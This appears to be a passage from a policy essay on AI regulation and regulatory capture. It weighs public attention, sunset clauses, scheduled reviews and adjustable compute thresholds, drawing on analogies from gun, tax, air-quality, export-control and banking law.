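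### Public attention

Concern about AI is unusually high. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll reported by Our World in Data, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

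In a study of referendums, Freitas-Groff found that policies were somewhat less persistent if they had received more news coverage beforehand. If the same is true of AI, a bad rule is less likely to survive through neglect. But attention would help to remove a rule only if enough of the people paying attention wanted it gone. Most of the public currently thinks AI is moving too fast, so high attention is more likely to lead to amendments that tighten the rules than ones that loosen them.

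Polls may also exaggerate the public's influence. Callander, following Olson, argues that politicians can ignore voters whose vote does not depend on an issue, and that organised groups count for more than opinion polls. A person can be very concerned about AI and still vote on the cost of living. VandeHei and Allen observed that Congress had passed no new law in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, even though the heads of several leading companies had backed its call for a slower pace.

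Public attention will probably fall at some point, if only because it is now so high. A rule that Congress passes after a frightening incident could then survive for decades in a form suited to the time it was passed. Millions of people would notice whether a pause was in force, but very few will follow a dispute over the definition of fine-tuning. Developers and evaluators will follow it closely, so public attention is least likely to prevent capture in the technical details.

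### Expiry dates

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so veto points make the law harder to keep instead of protecting it from repeal. In 1994 Congress banned the sale of many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban ended in 2004 because its supporters could not get it renewed.

Other expiry dates have had less effect. Congress scheduled the tax cuts of 2001 to end after 2010, but extended them for two years and then made most of them permanent. It also put an expiry date on the government's power to demand business records under the Patriot Act of 2001, then renewed that power several times before letting it lapse in 2020. These cases suggest that a sunset clause works best when a policy's supporters are weak or divided by the time it expires, and is much less reliable when the policy has built up a large group of beneficiaries.

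A sunset clause on approval rules could reduce the rents themselves. If a rule brings an established developer an extra $10 million a year indefinitely, that advantage is worth $200 million at 5% interest. If the rule will certainly end after five years, the advantage is worth about $43 million, so the developer has less reason to lobby for it. But if investors think each five-year renewal has an 80% chance of success, the value rises to about $116 million, so the clause reduces the rents less when people expect the rule to be renewed.

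A sunset clause on a pause would have the opposite problem. Automatic expiry may make a rule too easy to reverse when its main opponents are rich and organised. Companies that wanted to resume training would need to block renewal at only one stage, and they could plan for the expiry date from the day the pause began. A pause that was still necessary might end because the Senate ran out of time.

### Scheduled reviews

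A rule stays in force during a scheduled review. California's law already requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer each year from January 2027 and recommend whether to update them. The legislature does not have to act on the advice, so the department could identify threshold drift every year and the legislature could leave it uncorrected.

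American air-pollution law shows how reviews can fail. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its main air-quality standards every five years, but the agency has often been late. It set a standard for lead in 1978 and did not tighten it until 2008. Reviews of appliance standards have had more effect, but they have mostly made the rules stricter. A duty to review a policy therefore does not guarantee that anyone will correct it when it is too strict or too weak.

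Reviews are probably most useful for disclosure rules. Keeping an outdated reporting form for another year does little harm, and a shared timetable would let several states change their definitions together. If a review led to different changes in each state, compliance would cost more.

### Adjustable thresholds

Regulators who can change a threshold themselves can respond faster. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has the capabilities that create systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can amend that number without a new law, although the European Parliament or the national governments can object.

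An older limit on computing power shows that such adjustments can work. In 1996 the United States required a licence to export computers that could perform more than 2,000 million theoretical operations per second to military buyers in countries such as China and Russia. Ordinary computers soon reached that speed, and successive presidents raised the limit to 190,000 million by 2002, giving Congress time to review each change first. Without these increases, the controls would have covered a large and growing share of normal trade.

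The export limit only had to move in one direction, however. AI regulators may need to lower a compute threshold because algorithms have improved, or raise it because more harmless models are crossing it. Start-ups will lobby to raise it. Nobody has an equally strong commercial reason to want it lowered, except perhaps an established developer that wants its smaller rivals to face the same costs.

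In banking, a threshold written into law lasted eight years before Congress changed it in the way banks had asked. In 2010 Congress applied stricter supervision to banks with at least $50 billion in assets. Medium-sized banks complained about the cost, and in 2018 Congress raised the main threshold to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets shortly before it failed in March 2023. Critics blamed the looser rules, though the bank's managers and supervisors had also made serious mistakes.

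An agency could correct a plainly wrong threshold faster than Congress could, but this speed would also make the agency a more attractive target for lobbyists. Callander suggests creating a new agency for AI before the industry becomes more powerful, so that regulators are less likely to depend on the companies they regulate. The law could also require the agency to publish evidence of what models just above and just below the threshold can do, which would make it easier to spot a change that benefited only one group of companies.

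Some of these devices could work together. A limit on training might expire after two years but leave a waiting period in place until Congress repealed it, just as older price supports return when a farm bill expires. Companies that blocked renewal would get a milder restriction instead of none, so they would have more reason to negotiate the terms.
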